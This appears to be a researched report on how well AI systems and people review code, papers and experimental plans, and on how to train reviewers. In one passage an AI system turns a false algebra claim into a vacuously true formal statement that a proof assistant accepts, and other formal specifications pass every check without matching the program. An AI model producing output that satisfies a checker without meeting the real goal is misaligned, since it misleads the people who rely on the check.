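| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. The format somewhat favoured the AI reviewers, because each model could make at most five criticisms and had to support them with quotations, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine and had no such instruction. A person who makes three serious objections and six small corrections scores only 33% in the last column, however good the serious objections are.

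No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, so AI reviewers did find problems that people had missed. But pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The three models together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although they commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewers had commented on. Replacing one human reviewer with a model would barely reduce the variety of criticism an author receives, but replacing all three would reduce it a lot.

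Kim and colleagues say most of the incorrect criticisms arose because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's customs, lost track of material in long papers, or exaggerated minor problems.

#### Finding the error that sinks a paper

A reviewer can make several good criticisms and still miss the one error that invalidates the result. To test whether models can find such errors, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had language models rewrite passages of recent machine learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. This produced 713 flawed versions. Five models from 2025 then listed the passages they judged most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 did best, but the altered passage was among its first three candidates only 19% of the time and among its first ten 39% of the time. The other models included it in their first ten 20% to 35% of the time. Newer models may well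 do better.

#### Judging a plan before the experiment

An AI reviewer could save more work by rejecting a flawed experiment before anyone runs it. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and removed the results, leaving only the hypothesis and experimental plan. They used the original reviewers' soundness scores to decide which proposals counted as sound. Twelve models, the newest being GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the proposals.

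| Instruction | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The stricter instruction mostly made the models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound, and on average they got no better at telling the two apart. If half of the proposals were sound, the average model would be right 59% of the time with the standard instruction and 58% with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 63% to 69% by the same calculation. GPT-5.4 approved 35% of unsound proposals under the standard instruction, the lowest rate of any model, but it rejected every proposal under the strict one.

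These labels are imperfect because the original reviewers, unlike the models, had seen the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and experts often disagree about research plans, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

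### What people do with an AI review

Ideally, people working with an AI reviewer would keep its correct findings, discard its false alarms and add what it missed. An early and fairly encouraging test of this came in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer that didn't exist, so their main contribution in that experiment was to remove false alarms.

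*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result with GPT-4. Twenty-nine developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, each doing one review alone and another starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. When developers started from these reviews, their final reviews identified a median of 50%, the same as when they worked alone.

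If the developers had found half of the problems GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%). They added much less because they focused on the lines GPT-4 had already marked. Across all reviews, developers commented on 484 different lines when they worked alone and on 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. The AI review also did not save them time or make them more confident.

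Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, many of them minor. In a third version of the task, the researchers gave developers a review that named every planted problem and told them that an AI had written it. The developers nearly always kept the whole list, but they took as long as in the other two versions because they checked each item in the code. They did not look much beyond the list, just as the students with the cockpit computer had not looked much further when it failed to announce an event.

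GPT-4 is a very old model, and most of the planted problems concerned style and structure. A current AI reviewer that identifies 70% of the bugs could help people even if they find no others themselves. But people's habit of looking where the AI points may persist with better models, and it matters most for the flaws the AI misses.

Later evidence mostly concerns speed. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their own comments. Reviews tended to take longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fix as well as the original code, though the 3% rise in total time could be due to chance. In a later trial, Meta collapsed the fixes by default so that reviewers could concentrate on the author's code.

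*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. Decisions were faster when AI agents took part in the review, but review quality was no better. Projects choose when to use AI, so the comparison does not establish that the agents caused these results.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on. This is weak evidence about the AI reviews, because a pull request that no person comments on may be one that nobody wants. In 59 of 98 abandoned pull requests, less than about a third of the AI comments concerned a serious problem. The researchers identified such comments partly by keywords, which can miss a valid point made in ordinary language.

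### Flaws in much-reviewed software

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, gets unusually careful human review. A reader's comment on the news site LWN (2026) describes a test of Sashiko, Google's AI reviewer for kernel patches. Sashiko caught about half of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers later fixed. The account is second-hand, but the figure is similar to the 64% that Opus 5 reached in CRBugBench.

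Another reader replied that catching half of the bugs would be no help if Sashiko's other comments led developers to introduce even more. Coding agents carry the same risk, because an agent that acts on every comment can introduce a flaw when it responds to a false alarm. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes tests of this risk, including some tests that start with working code.

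AI systems have also found vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Security experts had been examining Firefox for two decades, so this is strong evidence that AI can find flaws that skilled people have missed. The model's catch rate is unknown because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed.

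Confirming such reports takes expert time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after receiving a flood of poor ones, many written with AI. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, fewer than one in 20 reports from 2025 described a real vulnerability.

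## Which review methods help people find more?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, most programmers who missed a defect had checked the code but were not looking for a particular error. The best-supported review methods either give the reviewer something specific to look for or require someone to write down what correct work must do, so that a machine can check it. More reading without a specific target helps less.

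### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a code change with two planted vulnerabilities. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The code put sensitive data into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, but told only some to look for security problems.

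| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, plus a general security checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, plus a short checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers found security flaws much more often when they were told to look for them. Braz and colleagues describe detection as eight times as likely, but that figure compares odds, not probabilities. The share of reviewers who found the weak algorithm roughly tripled. Almost half of the reviewers who got the instruction found the leak, compared with only one reviewer who didn't get it. Reviewers without the instruction often said they had concentrated on things like structure and readability, and a few did not see security as their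 job.

The checklists did not reliably improve results further, even though all seven items on the tailored one applied to the change. An item about logging led one reviewer to return to a line they had skipped. But a checklist could not supply missing knowledge, as when another reviewer considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. The earlier experiments that Braz and colleagues summarise also had mixed results. In one, students with a checklist found more problems than unguided readers and raised half as many false alarms, but three others showed no significant difference.

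The change contained only security flaws, so the experiment could not measure whether the instruction made reviewers miss other kinds of flaws. A reviewer looking for data leaks may pay less attention to errors in refunds. A team should therefore choose the instruction to suit each change, such as "try to read another customer's data" for the invoice page.

### Meetings, perspectives and second reviewers

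Michael Fagan of IBM formalised code inspection in 1976 as a method in which reviewers prepare alone and then meet, with set roles, to go through the work. The method makes it hard to approve something unread, but the meeting may add little. In a 1995 experiment with graduate students who inspected requirements documents, Porter, Votta and Basili found no net gain from meetings, because groups lost about as many correct findings as they added.

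Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer a different job. One reads as a tester and drafts test cases from the document, while another reads as a user and works through a typical task. Porter and colleagues tested a similar method, in which each reviewer followed a procedure aimed at one class of fault. Reviewers found about 35% more faults this way than with a checklist or no method, though later replications had mixed results. Like the security instruction, both methods replace "read this carefully" with a narrower task.

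A second reviewer helps most with flaws of medium difficulty. If one reviewer has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, at least one of two independent reviewers finds it with a chance of

1 − (1 − *p*)²

For the six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, adding a second independent reviewer would raise the average catch rate from about 40% to 59%, but the rate for the timetable defect only from 8% to 16%. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, two reviewers without the security instruction would have had a 6% chance of finding the leak and a 38% chance of finding the weak algorithm. A single reviewer with the instruction was more likely to find each flaw.

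Smaller changes give reviewers less to read at once. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon et al., 2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar reported that colleagues put off very large pull requests or reviewed them superficially. That is a good reason to split a change, but a small diff can still hide a latent flaw, as the three-line refund function did.

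### A property that exposes what examples miss

A programmer can test code by stating a property that must hold for every valid input, rather than by listing examples. A property-based testing tool then generates many inputs and looks for one that violates the property.

Suppose the subscription company lets customers pay in instalments, and an agent writes this function, which counts money in cents:

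```
def instalments(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. The agent's three tests pass.

| Total | Payments | Result | Sum | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 12 | 12 × $10.00 | $120.00 | Yes |
| $120 | 4 | 4 × $30.00 | $120.00 | Yes |
| $90 | 3 | 3 × $30.00 | $90.00 | Yes |
| $100 | 12 | 12 × $8.33 | $99.96 | No |

The payments should always add up to the total. For every total *T* ≥ 0 and every number of payments *n* ≥ 1,

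sum(instalments(*T*, *n*)) = *T*

The code drops the remainder of *T* divided by *n*, so with 12 payments it is wrong for 11 out of every 12 possible totals. A tool that tries random totals will find a failure almost at once. Many tools then search for a simpler failing case, such as one cent in two payments, which the function turns into two payments of zero. Someone has to know that the instalments must add up to the total, but nobody has to think of an example such as the $100 plan.

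One property is rarely enough. A function that charged the whole total in the first month and nothing afterwards would also satisfy this one, so the company needs a second property requiring that no two payments differ by more than a cent. A reviewer has to know the business to notice that the first property is incomplete.

Catching the original refund flaw requires testing that cancelling doesn't change the amount a customer is owed for unused months. A tool that checked this property on random sequences of purchases, cancellations and refund requests would find the zero refund even if nobody suspected the free plan's price. It would miss the flaw if the person who set it up left out cancellations.

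### Scenarios against AI reviewers

A specification can also be a set of concrete scenarios that a tool runs as tests. For the refund function, one might read, "Given a customer who paid $120 and cancelled after three months, when the customer asks for a refund, then the refund is $90." In three small experiments in March 2026, Zietsman (2026) compared such scenarios with AI reviewers that had no specification. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug in each.

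When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, Claude and the scenarios both found every one in all five runs. The second experiment, which included the interpolation bug described earlier, used rules from particular trades. The functions' descriptions stated those rules at first, but Zietsman had to remove them because Claude could compare the code with the description. An AI reviewer can evidently use a written rule when it has one.

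The third experiment used four AI reviewers, each of which reviewed every function five times. The scenarios again caught all five bugs.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Boundary of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
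| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All 20 reviews missed the medical rule that a code for the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis. The fuel function had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude asserted in every run that the swapped values were the official ones.

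The scenarios' perfect score means little, because Zietsman knew each bug before writing the scenario that caught it. A team that writes a specification in advance doesn't know what the bugs will be. A fairer test would use natural bugs and give the AI reviewers the specification too. The result for the medical rule is still a useful warning about rules missing from a model's training data, as a company's internal policies nearly always are.

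Zietsman also lists flaws that scenarios are unlikely to catch. Some depend on timing or hardware, and others concern the structure of the codebase, such as a half-finished move to a new design. The specification can also be wrong, so that every test based on it checks for the wrong behavior.

### Scans and gradual release

When a flaw gets past review, a team can add a static analysis rule that checks for it in every later change. After the refund error, the company could add a rule that flags any refund code outside the billing module if it reads a customer's current plan price. That rule would have caught the copy on the support screen. Zietsman mentions similar tools that enforce rules about which parts of a program may depend on each other.

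To find a logic bug, someone has to know the rule it breaks, and most rules about how a program should behave are unwritten. Breaking one rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest ones worked best.

Gradual release limits how many people are affected by the flaws that review misses. A company gives the new version to a small share of its customers, watches for trouble, and widens the release if it finds none. Suppose the company releases the refund function to 500 customers, each with a one-in-500 chance of cancelling and asking for a refund in the first week. The chance that the flaw affects at least one of them that week is 63% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

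Even then, monitoring has to measure the right thing. Counting crashes would not reveal the flaw, but tracking the share of refunds equal to zero might. A gradual release can also fail to expose a flaw that only unusual traffic triggers, as the Microsoft outage in November showed.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

A formal proof can cover every input instead of a sample. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

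Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. A system turned an existing set of these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

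The scope is precise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts it at 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. For each test program *P*, the theorem is roughly:

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *P*(*x*) exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

This is far stronger than any amount of fuzzing, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. But the theorem does not cover library functions that the test program never calls, larger inputs, or programs that run several threads. It also does not cover applications on other types of processor, which run different compiled code. Nor does it prove that the output is correct. The refund function never crashes, so a proof of this kind would hold for it despite its flaw.

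Proving that output is correct requires a fuller specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to its published standard. Experts wrote that standard in the 1990s, but nobody has written one for the subscription company's refunds.

#### Why the specification needs an expert

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) ask whether the formal model matches the real program and whether the specification expresses what people want. A proof checker cannot answer either question. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their examples are easy to check.

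Researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data consistent across several machines. Claude returned essentially the specification from the research paper that introduced Etcd's method for doing this. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored near 100% on syntax and around 46% on agreement with the program. Anthropic's proofs avoid much of this problem because they are about the compiled code itself.

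An algebra example illustrates the second question. An AI system was given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). Its formal version added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version is vacuously true, and a proof assistant accepts it. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original.

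Other supporters of formal methods also point out their limits. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, welcomes the new interest in TLA+, a language for modelling systems, but stresses that engineers must state a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+ cannot express some properties. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

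An expert therefore still has to judge the specification, but that can be much less work than reading the program. For example, two lines are enough to specify what the instalment function must do, however long its code becomes.

### What reviewers ask for before they approve

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, probably the same survey as in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

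| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval if one part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pauses the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Wants a summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
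| Wants a statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when AI had written the code (65.0% versus 52.1%), but less willing to treat passing tests as sufficient. Among those who found AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common reason was that the code might not fit the project's context and unwritten constraints.

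Actual practice can differ from these statements. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers mostly responded to the extra work by approving more changes without comment. Reasoning through "all critical cases" also works only if the reviewer thinks of them. The requests for ownership may be more useful, because a submitter who has to explain a change may discover that they can't.

### Judging before seeing the AI's opinion

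In the 2024 experiment, developers who started from GPT-4's review concentrated on the lines it had marked. An obvious remedy is to have people record their own findings before they read the AI's review.

Aðalsteinsson and colleagues had ten WirelessCar employees review two pull requests each, one with an AI assistant that offered a summary and possible problems at the start, and one with an assistant that answered only when asked. Most participants preferred to have the AI go first, especially on large or unfamiliar changes. One worried about being "colored" by its suggestions and missing something else, and proposed that the AI explain what the code does, then wait until the person has looked for problems before listing any others. The study recorded preferences and did not measure how many flaws people found.

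Experiments outside software give qualified support to having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design forced them to think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. People also liked the most effective designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

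Going first therefore protects a person's independence but can also make them reject good advice. They may be less likely to do so in code review, where they can often settle a disagreement by running the code. A team can also keep both lists of findings, while a radiologist has to give one diagnosis. Until someone measures how many flaws each method catches, the compromise from WirelessCar is a sensible default for risky changes but probably not worth the time for small ones.

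### Should people still read every line?

*Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) starts from the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Martin writes the requirements, has agents turn them into tests, relies on automatic rules and several AI reviewers, and then tries out the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports football scores, this means checking whether the scores match the games, whether any passwords leak, and whether replies arrive within 200 milliseconds. Martin accepts that some bugs will ship, and considers the speed worth it when agents can also fix them quickly.

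Others would rely on specifications or proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer code proven this way to handwritten code. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that work with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. Jonathan Corbet, a veteran Linux journalist, responded sarcastically to a similar essay: "We just have to get the specifications right in our vibe-coded future."

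Defenders of reading argue that it can reveal flaws that no requirement mentions. Beck, in *party of one for code review*, gives two reasons to keep reviewing code, which are to check that a change does what its author intended and to notice when the code's structure is becoming too tangled to change. The duplicated refund rule is a flaw of the second kind. Testing the billing page and the support screen separately, with ordinary customers, would not have revealed it.

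Some writers also value review for what reviewers learn. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes how teams used to learn how their system worked by reading each other's changes. 0x4d44, in *Coasting on reputation*, adds that review lets people propose alternatives, teach junior colleagues and share ownership of the code. Willison says submitters should review code themselves before sending it to colleagues. Even good code then takes time to review because, according to Greiler in *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, colleagues still have to work out the purpose, context and consequences of a change.

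The two sides are closer than they sound. Martin leaves the requirements and the final trial to people, and admits that a team that stops reading its code loses one way of learning it. Osmani uses agents to sort incoming pull requests and sees little need for close reading in a private project with no users. They differ mainly over whether a team can state in advance everything that matters about a change. A team can nearly do this for the football scores, but not for a ten-year-old billing system whose rules exist partly in people's memories.

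Neither side has a controlled comparison of teams that read the code and teams that don't. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams adopted more AI. Faros sells products to such teams, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of unread code from the effects of other changes. Martin's evidence is personal experience. How much a company loses when it stops reading code also depends on how well its people read it before. A reviewer with no particular question in mind found the data leak 3% of the time.

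### Matching the depth of review to the change

Osmani suggests three considerations: how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will live, and how many people need to understand it. Uber already estimates the risk of each change and directs reviewers to the risky ones, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. For latent flaws, reversibility should be a separate consideration, because a flaw that surfaces after months may have done harm that fixing it can't undo. Novelty should be another, because a team doing something for the first time has no past failures to learn from.

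The subscription company could apply these considerations as follows.

| Change | Harm if it is wrong | Can the company undo it? | New to the team? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a button | Trivial | In minutes | No | Automatic checks only |
| Page that lists a day's orders | Slow pages | Yes, by rolling back | No | AI review, a load test and gradual release |
| Refund calculation | Underpaid customers | Yes, if someone notices | Partly | Properties approved by a billing expert, a reviewer with a specific question, and a monitor for zero refunds |
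| Access to invoices | Exposure of private data | No | No | A reviewer who tries to break in, and a second who works separately, both before release |
| Move of all accounts to a new database | Lost or corrupted records | Only with a tested backup | Yes | Close reading by two people who know the old system, a rehearsal on a copy, and a move in stages |

Moving down the table costs more, so the company should do it only when the answers require it, though one bad answer can be enough. For example, the invoice page is routine work, but a leaked invoice can't be taken back.

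The level of review should depend on what the code touches, such as money, access or stored data, and not on the size of the diff or how confident the agent sounds in its summary. The refund function would have gone in the first row if size were the only criterion. If nobody on the team can say what a change could break, the company should treat it as new, even if the agent has written many similar ones.

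## How can reviewers be trained, and how do they keep the skill?

A rule that someone should try to break into the invoice page before release is useful only if the reviewer can think of a way in. The skill starts with knowing how similar systems fail. The reviewer then has to use that knowledge to form a specific suspicion, devise a check that could confirm or refute it, and judge how sure they are afterwards. For the refund function, a reviewer might suspect that cancelling changes the price, and check by cancelling a test account and asking for a refund.

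### When experience builds judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposing camps on whether to trust experts' intuitions, found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with regular patterns and enough opportunity to learn them, including prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders can learn to sense that a building is about to collapse because there are early signs and they soon find out what happened. Stock traders have no such signs to learn because the price already reflects any public information.

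Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and so spread the disease. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments where feedback misleads people in this way.

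Latent flaws follow patterns, such as a check whose result is out of date by the time the program acts on it. But reviewers lack feedback on the flaws they miss. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 changes a month, 2% of which contain a latent flaw. They will encounter about five such flaws a year. If they catch 40% of them, they will approve about three and see nothing go wrong at the time. When a flaw does surface, a colleague may repair it, and the reviewer may never hear about it.

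The same person can therefore be an expert in one part of the job and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. A senior developer soon finds out when code crashes but may never find out when it leaks data. The developer may feel equally sure about both, because confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, and a tidy diff looks coherent. Kahneman and Klein advise judging experts by their opportunities to learn rather than by their confidence.

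Some expert knowledge can be passed on even when the experts cannot explain it. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature. The researchers later turned the cues into a course for new nurses. A software team could similarly ask its senior reviewers what they first noticed about a flaw they caught and what they checked next.

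### Training with planted flaws

Besides helping a team estimate how many flaws it misses, seeded flaws can give reviewers the feedback that ordinary work withholds. A training scheme could work as follows:

1. A senior developer collects flaws that escaped the team's own reviews or caused incidents elsewhere, and recreates them in current code. They should be of several types, and all should pass the existing tests.
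2. The team mixes them into ordinary work at a known rate, such as one change in 20, and adds some changes that it has good reason to consider sound. Reviewers know about the scheme but not which changes belong to it. An automatic block stops a seeded flaw from joining the main codebase, whatever the reviewer decides.
3. The reviewer sees the answer immediately after deciding. If they missed the flaw, they also see an input that triggers it and the line that could have made them suspicious.
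4. The team records the catch rate for each type of flaw and the number of false alarms on the sound changes.

If one change in 20 contains a seeded flaw, a reviewer who reads 240 changes a year sees 12 seeded flaws, compared with about five natural ones, and later learns what each seeded flaw was. That is enough for practice but not for ranking reviewers, because someone who catches six of the 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

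Reviewers can practise judging their own certainty by writing down, before they see the answer, how likely the change is to be sound. If *p* is that probability, and *o* is 1 for a sound change and 0 for a flawed one, their error over many changes is

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A reviewer who writes 90% for ten changes, three of which turn out to be flawed, scores 0.25. Writing 70% each time would have scored 0.21.

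### An illustrative exercise set

These three illustrative exercises are set in the subscription company's code, and nobody has tested them on trainees. In each one, an agent wrote a change that passes its tests.

| Type | Change under review | Planted flaw | Check that exposes it | What the trainee should learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A page where customers edit their name and phone number | The server saves every field it receives, including ones the page does not show, such as `is_admin` | Send the form with `is_admin` set to true | An attacker can send more than the page offers |
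| Load | A price list that takes two seconds to calculate, so the program stores the result for an hour | When the hour is up, every request recalculates the list until the first calculation finishes | Delete the stored list, send 50 requests at once and count the calculations | Ask what happens when many requests arrive together |
| Maintenance | A 10% discount for customers on the yearly plan | The code recognises the plan by its displayed name, "Yearly" | Rename the plan "Annual" in a test copy and compare the bills | Ask which harmless-looking change would break the code later |

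The load flaw is invisible with one user. At 200 requests per second, about 400 requests would start the same calculation before the first one finished.

Trainees should write down their suspicion before they run anything, so that the trainer can tell a lucky find from a reasoned one. The trainer can name the type of flaw in early rounds but should not in later ones, because real changes come without that hint. The exercises should also include a change that looks wrong at first but is fine, such as a database query inside a loop that never runs more than three times. This lets trainees practise dropping a suspicion when the evidence goes against it.

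### Results from airports and radiology

Airports already train and test their security screeners with planted targets. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they detected it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

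At the airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the projected items. Their catch rate for real threats could be lower, because some projected items look fake. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% of the projected images had a visible artefact or showed an unrealistic scene. In one image an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in another a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag.

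Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could end up looking for artefacts instead of weapons. Reviewers could likewise learn to spot signs of planting if seeded flaws differed in style from the surrounding code or appeared in a file unrelated to the change.

Training away from the checkpoint has produced large gains for airport security screeners. At one European airport, 97 screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week with software that adapted the difficulty to each person, while 112 colleagues used a conventional program. After six months, the first group had improved a great deal and the second not at all. The first group had also learned to detect bombs as well as guns, although bombs had been much harder to detect at the start. It even improved on weapons that were missing from the software's library but shaped like ones in it. Screeners need to keep practising to maintain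 their performance, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, and international regulations require it.

#### Does the skill transfer to new kinds of flaw?

The gains may not extend to targets that look different. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters, with extra trials added that always contained a target. When every extra trial contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. When a fifth of the extra trials contained the other letter, students got slightly better at finding it too. In an eye-tracking version, participants looked first at the shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, but they did not inspect more of the display before concluding that it held no target.

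On this evidence, a team that plants only access-control flaws should not expect its reviewers to find more race conditions. But code reviewers can apply a general principle, such as asking what an attacker might send, so they may transfer more of what they learn than people searching for letters. Until someone measures this, a varied set of flaws is the safer choice. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* describes experiments that also support variety. Novices learned to find fractures in pelvic X-rays, and practice with more images led to better results on new ones. After several hundred examples, the five best reached about 90% accuracy, similar to that of certified radiologists, but fractures may be unusually easy to see.

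Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have a feedback problem much like that of code reviewers. In rich countries, screening finds roughly 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, and it can take several years to gather enough results to judge one reader, according to *Look how far we have come*. Australian radiologists can therefore practise on yearly sets of 60 mammograms with known answers. A set takes about two hours and ends with a summary of how well the reader did. *Radiologist Self-training* cites research in which regular practice improved performance by up to 30%.

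*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), by Ruef and colleagues, reports on a secure-coding contest in which teams built programs and then attacked each other's. Teams that had built successful programs were significantly better at finding security bugs in other teams' work. This may be because building teaches people where programs break, or because strong programmers are good at both building programs and finding bugs.

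### The practice that automation removes

If building does teach people to find flaws, reviewers who no longer build may lose the skill or never acquire it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. The operators then rarely do the task, so their skills fade. When they have to take over, something unusual has gone wrong, and they need more skill than before.

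Bainbridge added that the problem is hard to see in the first generation of supervisors, who learned the job by doing it by hand, but their successors will not have had that experience. People get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators can take manual control for a while on each shift or train on simulators, but nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, or seed one in work for review.

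Unlike the operators in Bainbridge's examples, a code reviewer rarely has to act within seconds and can look up what they have forgotten. But a reviewer who has forgotten that a payment request can time out and run twice has no reason to look it up.

### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after.

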